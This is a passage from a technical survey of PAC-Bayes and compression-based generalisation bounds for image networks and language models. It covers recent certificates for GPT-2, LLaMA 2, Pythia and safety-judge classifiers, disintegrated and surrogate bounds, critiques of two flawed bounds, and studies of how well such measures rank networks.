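where w₀ is the random initialisation, A is a fixed random matrix and v is a vector of d numbers, with d far below the number of weights. Training adjusts only v. A random seed chosen in advance generates w₀ and A, so the code only has to contain v. Harder tasks need a larger d, so the length of the description adapts to the task. To avoid storing a huge matrix, they built A from two much smaller ones.

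The next step rounds each entry of v to one of L levels. Training learns the levels along with v. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the program computes gradients as if v had not been rounded, a common trick called the straight-through estimator. Finally, arithmetic coding gives shorter codes to common levels. If H is the entropy of the level frequencies in bits, the description takes at most

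⌈d·H⌉ + L·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits.

The middle term is the number of bits needed to store the value and frequency of each level. Recording the choice of d, L and the other settings adds only a few bits.

The best MNIST result used d = 1,000 and L = 7. Since H cannot exceed log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81, the formula gives at most 2,992 bits, or 0.37 KB, close to the reported 0.38 KB. The reported size is about 2,160 nats, or 0.036 per training image. The bound was 11.6%, so the compressed network must have misclassified about 4% of the training images.

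The next table gives the bounds at 95% confidence. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Each training error is the value that, combined with the size of the code, gives the bound. The last two columns are for priors learned from part of the training data.

| Data set | Size of code | Implied training error | Bound, fixed prior | Best earlier bound, fixed prior | Bound, learned prior | Data used for learned prior |
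| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 4% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 1.4% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 32% | 58.2% | 89.9% | 16.6% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 63% | 94.6% | 100% | 44.4% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 73% | 93.5% | 96.5% | 40.9% | 50% |

The fixed-prior bounds for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were the first informative ones. They still compare fairly well with later results, since García-Pérez and colleagues reached only 74% on CIFAR-10 in 2025 with Gaussian priors that used no data. But the compressed networks are poor classifiers. The ImageNet bound is three points better than that of Zhou and colleagues, although the network behind it seems to make twice as many training errors as theirs. The bound still improves because the network's description is so much shorter.

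For the learned priors, Lotfi and colleagues replaced w₀ with weights from ordinary training on part of the data. They then searched over d as before, and d = 0 gave the best bound on every data set. The posterior was therefore the prior's centre, and the certificate was in effect a held-out test bound on the remaining images. The CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2% to 16.6% because the KL term excluded everything learned from the first 80% of the images, not because compression improved. Lotfi and colleagues concluded that only the fixed-prior bounds can help to explain generalisation.

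Pretraining on data from a different task can shorten the description of a network while keeping the bound valid. Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet lowered the bound on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 35.1%, with a code of 1.0 KB. The pretrained network was much larger than the one trained from scratch, but the code length depends only on the change from the starting weights w₀.

Two comparisons help to show where the improvement came from. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the random subspace with pruning and kept the other steps, the MNIST bound rose to 47.9% and the CIFAR-10 bound to 100%. Replacing SGD with gradient descent on the full data set made much less difference, giving bounds of 11.2% on MNIST and 61.4% on CIFAR-10. Good bounds therefore do not depend on the randomness of SGD, at least on these tasks.

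### Language models: bounding the loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, given the preceding text. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token, in bits per token. Assigning equal probability to all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

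The theorems used so far need a loss with a known range, but this loss has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solved the problem by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the V tokens:

smoothed probability = (1 − α)·(model's probability) + α/V.

The loss then lies in an interval of length Δ = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α ). For GPT-2 with α = 0.1, Δ is 18.8 bits, and smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits. A smaller α distorts the predictions less but widens the interval. One can choose α after training because the code can include its value.

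Tokens in a text also depend on each other, whereas the theorem needs independent examples. The 2023 paper therefore treated each document as one example, whose loss is the average over its tokens. With m documents, the bound is

R ≤ r + Δ·√( [ ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ] / 2m ).

This is the square-root form, multiplied by the range of the loss. The model needs a short description for the bound to be tight, because the sample size is the number of documents. The training set, OpenWebText, has 9 billion tokens but roughly a thousand times fewer documents.

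To fit within this limit, the 2023 paper combined the random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change in each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. The combined method, SubLoRA, trains those matrices inside the subspace. These are the results for GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained from scratch.

| Training method | Bound, bits per token | Loss on validation text |
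| --- | --- | --- |
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
| Random subspace alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |

The best bound is only 1.6 bits above the measured loss, but the model is very poor. Its loss is more than twice that of an ordinarily trained model, and the text it generates is often ungrammatical. The bound on its next-token error is 96.4%. Larger models, with 354 to 849 million weights, have bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits, slightly better than the smallest model's, even though the researchers tried fewer settings.

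Measuring the loss on all of OpenWebText would have taken three days on eight processors. Lotfi and colleagues instead sampled 10,000 documents, which took 45 minutes on one processor, and added a second square-root term to the bound to account for the sampling error.

### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count every token as a data point in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. For each position in the training text, they compared the model's loss on the actual token with its expected loss if that token were redrawn after the same preceding text. Given the preceding text, this difference has an average of zero, so the differences form a martingale difference sequence. Azuma's inequality limits the sum of such a sequence much as Hoeffding's inequality limits a sum of independent variables.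 The bound keeps its form, but m is now the number of tokens.

The guarantee also changes to cover the model's average loss on new continuations of the training contexts, not on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this loss is still meaningful because many contexts have a wide range of plausible continuations. They estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2 and found correlations of 98–99% with performance on other tasks. This is weak evidence, since larger versions of GPT-2 do better by almost any measure.

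With so many more examples, the model's description can be longer without making the bound too loose. For the 124-million-weight GPT-2, SubLoRA's bound on the new quantity was 10.49 bits, but rounding the publicly released weights gave 7.61. The rounded model still wrote fluent text. The bounds for the 355- and 774-million-weight versions were 8.50 and 10.47 bits.

Lotfi and colleagues tested whether the bound reflected more than simple word statistics by applying it to Markov chains, which predict a token from a fixed number of preceding ones. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. With more preceding tokens, the table of probabilities grew too large and the bound worsened, reaching 22.4 bits with four tokens. A version of GPT-2 restricted to four preceding tokens had a bound of 7.9 bits.

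The largest models came from Meta's LLaMA 2 family. Lotfi and colleagues evaluated existing versions with weights rounded to 2, 3 or 4 bits on Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens. Random guessing in this setting gives a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

| Model | Bound with 2-bit weights | Bound with 3-bit weights | Bound with 4-bit weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 4.35 | 4.49 |
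| LLaMA 2, 13 billion weights | 4.52 | 4.76 | 4.96 |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 6.14 | 6.77 | 7.33 |

All the bounds are informative, but they increase with model size. At exactly 2 bits per weight and a loss range of 15 bits, the complexity term is about 1.0 bit for 7 billion weights and 3.0 bits for 70 billion. The rest of each bound, a little over 3 bits, comes from the training loss, smoothing and sampling. The larger model has the lower training loss, but the difference is too small to offset its longer description.

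The method gives tighter bounds when the vocabulary is small. For a 94-million-weight model of antibody sequences, which use 29 tokens, the bound was 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for random guessing. The measured validation loss was about 1.0 bit, assuming the paper's figure of 0.30 uses base-10 logarithms, as its figure for random guessing does. Conditioning on training contexts is also more natural here, since designers usually start from known antibodies.

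### A bound that uses the variance of the loss

The square root in Azuma's inequality is costly when the losses vary little. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replaced it with an inequality of a type due to David Freedman, which takes the variation into account. With losses in nats and C for the description cost per token, also in nats, their bound is

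R ≤ r + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C) + (quantisation gap).

Here r is the training loss of the original model, and R is the risk of its rounded and smoothed version. The quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from rounding, and √(2C) accounts for smoothing. Σ measures how far the losses differ from their expected values under the model's own probabilities. Unlike the true variance, it can be computed from the training text. The range of the loss now multiplies C instead of √C, which is an improvement when C is small.

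Finzi and colleagues studied models trained with about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. With 3-bit weights, C is then 3·ln 2/20 ≈ 0.10. In their rounded example with 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the terms are

1.2 + 0.03 + 0.47 + 0.1 ≈ 1.8 nats.

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, or 5.5 bits. Guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats. Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of about 2.5 nats for the same description, before allowing for smoothing and rounding. The gain over Azuma's inequality is moderate because C is not very small at this ratio of weights to tokens.

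They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of public models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, but left out the largest because they could not round its weights successfully. They used 4-bit weights, for which the formula gives a penalty of about 2.2 nats at a billion weights, plus the quantisation gap. The bound improves as the models grow because the training loss, Σ and the quantisation gap fall. Its two largest penalties do not contribute to the improvement, because they depend only on C, which stays the same when weights and training tokens grow together.

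C itself might fall with model size under a different measure of the information in a model. Suppose a sender and a receiver train identical copies of a model while the sender transmits the training text, encoding each token with the current model. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the text with the final model, gives an estimate of the information in the model. This estimate equals the area between the training loss curve and the final loss.

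For Pythia, the estimated code length grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the code length per token falls as models grow. The estimate was higher than the code length from 4-bit rounding at every size tested, but was predicted to fall below it at 20 to 30 billion weights. Finzi and colleagues note that the subtracted code length is itself an estimate and not a strict lower bound, so the resulting values are evidence of how bounds might scale but don't carry the guarantee of an explicit code.

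### Certifying a few bits of fine-tuning

The tightest results for language models bound a much simpler loss and count only a small change to an existing model. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified models that classify a prompt and its reply as safe or unsafe. Each starts from a public model already trained for this kind of task. That model is part of the prior, as the pretrained image network was in 2022, so the code describes only the fine-tuning.

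Their most compact method changes each weight matrix W₀ to

W₀ + U·S·(v₁·A₁ + … + v_u·A_u)·Vᵀ.

U, S and V come from a standard factorisation of W₀, and the matrices A are random. All of these stay fixed during training, which adjusts only v, a list of one to four numbers shared by all the matrices in a layer. After training, the program rounds each of these numbers to a few bits.

At this size, the rounding scales can take more space than the numbers. In a model with 32 layers, one 2-bit number per layer takes 64 bits, and a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512. Lamb and colleagues used a single scale for the whole model, which reduced the total from 576 bits to 80.

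Their certificate uses a generalised form of a bound by Olivier Catoni. With c = [ KL(Q‖P) + ln( (2 + √(2n))/δ ) ] / n, it gives

R ≤ [ 1 − exp(−γ·r − c) ] / ( 1 − e^(−γ) ) for all γ > 0 at once.

Earlier compression papers used a version that requires either fixing γ in advance or adding a penalty to the bound for searching over it. Here one can choose the best γ without a penalty. The result is the same as inverting the binary kl, because for R above r, kl(r‖R) is the largest value over γ of −γ·r − ln(1 − R + R·e^(−γ)). The bound differs from Maurer's theorem only in its logarithmic term, which is about 0.3 nats smaller.

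The improvement over the square-root form is larger. The smallest of their four data sets has 792 examples, so the budget is 0.088 with the 80-bit description and δ = 0.05. If the model misclassifies 10% of those examples, the generalised Catoni bound gives 27%, compared with 31% for the square-root form. With separate scales for each layer, it would give 59%.

Lamb and colleagues tested five models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. They certified both the error rate and the Brier loss, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label. The single-scale method had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, data set and loss, while ordinary LoRA's certificates were always vacuous. On the largest data set, with about 300,000 examples, the LoRA descriptions took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The single-scale method's certificates on that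 data set were between 16.9% and 22.6%, and its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than LoRA's.

With that many examples, an 80-bit description adds less than one percentage point to the training error, so the certificate depends almost entirely on how well such a restricted change can fit the data. Rounding to 2 bits therefore gave the best average certificates on the two smallest data sets, while 4 bits was better on the two largest.

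These certificates assume that the starting model's training did not use the certification examples, which is hard to verify when the examples come from public benchmarks.

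## 2018 to 2026: Guarantees for one fixed network

Most of the certificates so far apply to a stochastic predictor, but people normally deploy a network with fixed weights. Compression bounds cover a fixed network, though usually a compressed one that makes more errors. Several lines of work try to certify the ordinary trained network.

### Why a low average error is not enough

A stochastic predictor can be accurate even when the network at the mean of its posterior is wrong on every input. Suppose the true label is the sign of a number x, and a predictor with a single weight w outputs the sign of (w² − 0.0001)·x. The predictor is wrong on every input if w is within 0.01 of zero, and right on every input otherwise. Let the prior P and posterior Q both be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mean network has w = 0, so it is always wrong, but only 0.8% of draws from Q fall within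 0.01 of zero, so the stochastic predictor has an error of 0.8%. With 60,000 examples, the stochastic predictor's certificate is just below 1%.

Trained networks rarely behave this badly, and the mean network usually performs at least as well as the random networks drawn around it, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

The PAC-Bayes theorem also gives a bound for the majority vote, which outputs the class that the most draws from Q choose. The vote can be wrong only on inputs where at least half of the draws are wrong. By Markov's inequality, such inputs have a total probability of at most 2R(Q), so the vote's error is at most twice the certificate, or 32.2% for the 2017 certificate of 16.1%. The vote's error can be nearly twice the average error. For example, if 51 of 101 equally likely networks err on the same 10% of inputs and no network errs elsewhere, the average error is 5.05%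 and the vote's error is 10%.

For a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, the majority vote over random weights gives the same predictions as the classifier with the mean weights, because the noise is symmetric. John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor used this fact in 2002 to certify a fixed linear classifier. Deep networks lack this symmetry, so the vote and the mean network can disagree.

### Limiting how far the outputs move

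If noise in the weights hardly changes a network's outputs, a guarantee for the noisy network should carry over to the fixed one. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2018. It uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that, with probability at least ½, the noise moves every class score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Every margin then moves by less than γ/2. An error of the fixed network therefore implies that the noisy network has a margin below γ/2, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits how often that happens. The result is

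R(w) ≤ r_γ(w) + 4·√( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ) ] / (n − 1) ),

where r_γ(w) is the share of training examples on which the fixed network's margin is below γ.

With the 2017 divergence of 5,144 and 55,000 images, the factor of 4 raises the second term to about 1.2, which makes the bound vacuous. The condition on the noise is a bigger problem because it must hold for every possible input. To satisfy it, Neyshabur and colleagues multiplied together the maximum factor by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of ten layers can stretch its input threefold, the product is about 59,000. The permitted noise shrinks by roughly this factor, and the KL divergence grows with the square of that factor.

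Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter removed this product in 2019. They measured how well the network resists noise on the training data, then proved that this resistance carries over to new data. Their guarantee assumes that the inputs to the hidden units are not too close to zero on the training examples.

Bounds based on products of layer norms remain extremely loose. Bazinet and colleagues computed a recent bound of this kind, by Tomer Galanti and colleagues, for ordinary trained networks. The upper bound on the error was over 300 million per cent on MNIST and about 4 × 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10.

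### Certifying a single draw

A disintegrated bound covers one network drawn from the posterior and then kept. Olivier Catoni, and separately Gilles Blanchard and François Fleuret, introduced such bounds in 2007, and Omar Rivasplata and colleagues proved a general version in 2020. Applied to the binary kl, it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of w from Q,

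kl( r(w) ‖ R(w) ) ≤ [ ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The bound replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) over Q, with the value of this logarithm at the drawn weights w. The proof is shorter than the usual one because a single use of Markov's inequality covers both the sample and the draw of weights. This works because averaging exp(f(w))·P(w)/Q(w) over Q gives the average of exp(f(w)) over P.

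This theorem, unlike the ordinary one, holds only for the posterior that a given algorithm returns and for one draw from it. Drawing ten networks and keeping the best requires dividing δ by ten.

The bound is only slightly looser than the ordinary one. If P and Q are Gaussians with the same variance in every direction, the log ratio varies around the KL divergence with a standard deviation of √(2·KL). For a divergence of 5,000 nats, the standard deviation is 100 nats, or 2% of the divergence.

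Training on the log ratio is harder. In a network with 471,000 weights and a divergence of 5,000, the random part of its gradient is about seven times as long as the systematic part. In *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, Paul Viallard and colleagues therefore replaced the log ratio with the Rényi divergence of order α, a quantity that does not depend on the draw:

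D_α(Q‖P) = ln( average over P of (Q(w)/P(w))^α ) / (α − 1), for α > 1.

Their bound is

kl( r(w) ‖ R(w) ) ≤ [ D_α(Q‖P) + ((2α − 1)/(α − 1))·ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n) ] / n.

They report that training with this version was more stable and gave better results. But for equal-variance Gaussians, D_α is exactly α times the KL divergence, so α = 2 doubles the largest term. At a training error of 2.8% on 55,000 images, doubling a divergence of 5,144 raises the certificate from 16% to about 25%. An α of 1.03 would add only about 280 nats to a divergence of 5,000. Another option is to train with an ordinary PAC-Bayes objective and use the log ratio only for the final certificate.

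*Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) builds on the log-ratio form to derive bounds for arbitrary measures of a network's complexity. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* applies disintegration to voting classifiers so that the guarantee holds for a single vote instead of a distribution over votes.

The drawn network still has the posterior's noise in its weights. In 2017 the stochastic predictor made about twice as many test errors as the network trained with SGD, and a single draw would typically make a similar number.

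### Certifying a surrogate and measuring disagreement

Bazinet and colleagues leave the deployed network f unchanged and certify a different predictor h, the surrogate. Whenever f is wrong and h is right, the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + (probability that f and h disagree).

Checking for disagreement requires no labels. One runs both predictors on m fresh inputs, counts the disagreements and applies the exact binomial bound used for a held-out test set. The network f can have any architecture and training method, as long as neither f nor h was trained on those inputs.

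The targets were a convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with a test error of 5.84%. The unlabelled inputs were 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images, set aside from the training data. On MNIST, 1,000 to 2,000 images would have been enough for a tight bound. These are the average certificates for the targets over five runs, at 99% confidence.

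| How the surrogate was certified | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Trained on a subset chosen by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Trained on the best subset from other selection methods | 21.50% | 81.72% |
| Compression bound | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |

The best result on both data sets uses no PAC-Bayes theory. Its surrogate is an ordinary network trained on a random part of the labelled data and certified by a held-out test on the rest. The compression and PAC-Bayes surrogates also started from networks trained on 20% to 70% of the data.

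The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 had a certificate of 14.0%, so disagreement accounts for the other half of the 28.1%. Much of this is double counting, because an example that the surrogate gets wrong and the target gets right counts as both a surrogate error and a disagreement. The sum therefore cannot fall below 2R(h) − R(f), which is about 16.8% for this surrogate, however much data is available. Sampling also adds some looseness. On MNIST, Bazinet and colleagues used 2,000 draws, which adds roughly 0.8 percentage points to the surrogate's measured error before the PAC-Bayes bound is applied.

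The images treated as unlabelled in these experiments had labels, which the method ignored. An ordinary held-out test using those labels would have certified the targets at about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.6% on CIFAR-10. The method is therefore most useful when fresh inputs are plentiful but labelling them is expensive.

A surrogate can also be trained to imitate the target on the unlabelled inputs, but its description length then counts twice in the bound. Bazinet and colleagues did this for DistilBERT and GPT-2 language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The loss was a form of squared error with a maximum of 0.18. The certificates were 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, compared with test losses of 0.012 and 0.010.

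The disagreement bound is also useful when neither network has a certificate. For both language models, it showed that rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the error rate by at most about two percentage points.

### Certifying a network through its representation

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, also certify an unmodified network by comparing it with other predictors. They split the training data into five folds and train five extra networks, each on four of the folds. For each extra network, they build a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the most common label among the training examples with the most similar activations in the last hidden layer.

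The certificate for the network trained on all the data is the sum of upper limits on three rates:

1. the nearest-neighbour classifier's error on the fold left out of training;
2. its disagreement with the fold network on the same examples;
3. the disagreement between the fold network and the full network on new, unlabelled inputs.

The last rate uses the standard test images without their labels. The bound involves no prior, posterior or KL divergence.

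| Data set | Network | Test error | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformer | 12.3% | 31.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small vision transformer | 37.1% | 99.3% |

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The remaining 3.7 points come from the confidence limits.

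The nearest-neighbour classifier makes the certificate unnecessarily loose. The left-out fold has labels and the fold network wasn't trained on it, so one could measure the network's error there directly. That error can't exceed the sum of the first two rates. If it were 5%, the certificate would be about 8% instead of 12.4%. This simpler approach would be the random-subset method of Bazinet and colleagues, with 80% of the data in the subset.

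The classifier is mainly useful for showing whether the hidden layer groups images by class. Göring and colleagues tested whether this grouping matters by adding a penalty that pushed apart the representations of images from the same class. The networks still fitted nearly all the training data, but their test accuracy fell towards chance.

In another of their experiments, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01 in the weights of a ResNet-18 cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier on the equally noisy representation reached 84%. The final linear layer seems to be the most fragile part of the network, so it may limit how much noise a PAC-Bayes posterior can contain.

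The paper's lowest figures, 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 23.1% on ImageNet, apply only to nearest-neighbour classifiers built on DINOv2, a public vision model pretrained on other data. Each is an ordinary held-out test bound computed from about 10,000 labelled images.

### Two bounds that random labels contradict

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report informative certificates for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. One large vision transformer had a certificate of 30% and a validation error of 20%. Their method divides the space of examples into K regions and counts the training examples in each. The computable version of the bound is the training error plus a penalty that depends only on these counts and a few constants. The theorem holds regardless of how the network was trained.

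Such a theorem cannot be correct as stated. For 1.28 million images spread evenly over 100 regions, the penalty can be as low as about 24 percentage points at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. The theorem would limit that network's error to about 29%, but its true error is 99.9%. The proof seems to go wrong in a step that treats the network as if it had been fixed before the sample was drawn.

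Bazinet and colleagues also object that Than and Phan choose the regions by clustering the training data, although the theorem appears to require a partition fixed in advance. When the regions were computed from separate data, the bound was 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of random guessing.

*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) proposes a bound with a similar problem. A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over probability distributions. To draw a network from the prior, one draws a random data distribution from such a process and trains on it. To draw from the posterior, one trains on a random reweighting of the real training data plus a little synthetic data. The guarantee is meant for networks randomly drawn from the posterior, but the training errors below appear to come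 from ordinary trained networks. The results are for ten-class MNIST.

| Network | Parameters | Training error | Test error | Weight-space bound | Dirichlet-process bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 7,850 | 7.38% | 7.65% | 45.2% | 16.08% |
| Fully connected, 2 layers | 101,770 | 1.57% | 2.62% | 148.2% | 10.27% |
| LeNet-5 | 110,578 | 0.65% | 1.00% | 153.4% | 9.35% |
| Wide convolutional | 390,410 | 0.68% | 1.02% | 287.7% | 9.38% |
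| Fully connected, 4 layers | 600,970 | 1.41% | 2.27% | 357.5% | 10.11% |
| Deep convolutional | 4,203,522 | 0.08% | 0.82% | 946.8% | 8.78% |

In every row, the Dirichlet-process bound is the training error plus 8.70 points. This penalty depends on how many training images fall into each of 256 cells, not on the network or the labels. A network that had memorised random labels would therefore get a certificate of about 8.7%, despite a true error of 90%.

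The proof bounds the KL divergence incorrectly. Training cannot increase the divergence between two distributions over data sets, so the divergence between the resulting weight distributions is at most the divergence between the two Dirichlet processes. Counting only the mass in each cell cannot increase the divergence either, so the cell divergence has the same upper bound. The theorem then uses the cell divergence as an upper bound on the weight divergence, but their shared bound doesn't show which of the two is larger. With the uniform base distribution used here, the divergence between the Dirichlet processes is infinite, because posterior draws put positive probability on the exact training images and prior draws put none there.

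Vashishtha also argues that weight-space PAC-Bayes bounds become vacuous above about 100,000 parameters. Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 bound of 22.3% on two-class MNIST, for a network with 2.4 million parameters, contradicts this. Clerico and colleagues obtained a bound of 13.5% on ten-class MNIST for a network with 1.2 million weights, using no data for the prior. With learned priors, the bounds are below 2% for similar networks and still informative for networks with 13 million weights on CIFAR-10. All of these bounds, like the Dirichlet-process bound, apply to stochastic predictors.

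The high figures in the weight-space column come from a poor choice of prior. Vashishtha gives each weight a prior standard deviation of 1, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.048 for all the networks except the linear one. This mismatch alone adds 2.54 nats per weight to the bound's complexity term. For 4.2 million weights, it produces a bound of about 943%, nearly all of the reported 946.8%. Choosing the prior's variance from a grid, as Dziugaite and Roy did, would remove the mismatch and add a few nats to the complexity term.

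## 2019 to 2026: How the bounds compare with measured test error

A bound can be valid without being useful. To choose between networks, one needs a bound that rises and falls with the test error, whatever its absolute level. Replacing a test set requires a bound about as low as the one that test data would give. Many researchers also hope to use the bound to explain why trained networks generalise, but it is harder to check whether it does.

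### Ranking networks

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 versions of their convolutional network for MNIST to test whether certificates could replace a validation set. They ran their usual search over six settings, such as the prior's scale and the dropout rate, but used only a tenth of the training images so that some versions would perform badly. The certificate rose clearly with the stochastic predictor's test error, and less closely with that of the network at the posterior mean. The results were much more scattered among the worst networks than among the best. In a second experiment, they fixed the settings and varied the depth and width of fully connected networks, and the relation was again roughly linear.

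The 600 runs are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because they used learned priors. If half of the 6,000 images went into the prior, as in the main experiments, the certificate was computed on the other 3,000. The posterior stays close to a learned prior, so the certificate is close to the error rate on 3,000 held-out images plus a margin. It would track the test error even if the KL term were uninformative.

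With random priors, the certificates in the same paper often rank networks wrongly. Of the four training objectives on MNIST, Bayes by Backprop gave the lowest test error but also the highest certificate, so choosing the network with the lowest certificate would have given a higher test error. For both architectures, ranking the objectives by certificate puts four of the six pairs in the wrong order, partly because the objectives weight the KL term differently.

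In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran a much larger test with a cruder PAC-Bayes quantity. They varied seven settings (batch size, dropout rate, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser), with three values for each, and trained the resulting 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 until the cross-entropy reached 0.01. Repeated runs and a second data set, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They ranked the networks by the gap between test error and training error, which is almost the same as ranking them by test error because nearly all had a training error below 1%.

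To compute its PAC-Bayes measure, the study adds Gaussian noise of the same size to every weight and increases it until the training error reaches 10%. The measure is then essentially the length of the weight vector divided by the size of the noise, which is the ratio that determines the KL divergence when the prior is centred at the origin. The study does not optimise a posterior, and the resulting bounds would almost certainly be vacuous, so it tests quantities used in PAC-Bayes bounds rather than the bounds themselves.

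The scores below are Kendall rank correlations, meaning the share of network pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The second column of scores averages over groups of networks that differ in only one setting, to avoid rewarding measures that track just one setting. A measure based only on network depth would score 0.362 over all pairs but 0.11 on this average.

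| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time | Depth only | Width only | Dropout only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAC-Bayes, random noise | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.086 | −0.076 |
| Sharpness, worst-case perturbation | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | 0.185 | −0.359 |
| Sharpness, perturbation scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.270 |
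| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.166 | −0.833 |
| Bound from spectral norms of layers | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.240 | −0.762 |
| True gap plus noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.657 |

A score of 0.293 means the PAC-Bayes measure ordered about 65% of the pairs of networks correctly. That is much better than counting parameters, which ranked networks backwards because larger ones generalised better. But the PAC-Bayes measure did no better than chance when only the width or the dropout rate changed.

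Worst-case sharpness uses the perturbation that raises the loss most, whereas the PAC-Bayes measure uses a random one. Worst-case sharpness always gives a looser bound, yet it ranked the networks better, so a tighter bound does not necessarily give a better ranking. The negative score for distance from initialisation is a problem for the certificates of 2017 and later, because the KL divergence depends directly on this distance when the prior is centred on the initial weights. The divergence also depends on how much noise the network tolerates, which could offset the effect of distance.

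*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) interprets the scores of 0.360 and 0.398 as a sign that the two measures have limited explanatory power. Both measures combine sharpness with the size of the weights through a fixed formula. The paper drops the formula and examines how much sharpness and weight size can explain together.

### Averages and worst cases

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to judging measures by their average success. They argued that a theory of generalisation should predict reasonably well throughout the range it is meant to cover, so its worst failure matters more. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments, recording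 how often each measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap.

Every measure, including those that did well on average, was wrong 100% of the time for some change of settings, so none did better than a coin flip by the worst-case standard. The results were better for single settings. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. None reliably predicted the effect of width or depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures succeeded in a large fraction of cases. Measures based on weight norms did best for changes in the learning rate.

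A measure can work in one range and fail in another, and the support vector machine is the easiest example to understand. Its error can be bounded using the length of the learned weight vector, and that length may track the error well across data sets. Yet doubling the vector after training changes no prediction. The length results from the data and the training method, so it tracks the error only if nothing else changes it. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that each such bound works only within a limited range, and that experiments should find the limits of that range.

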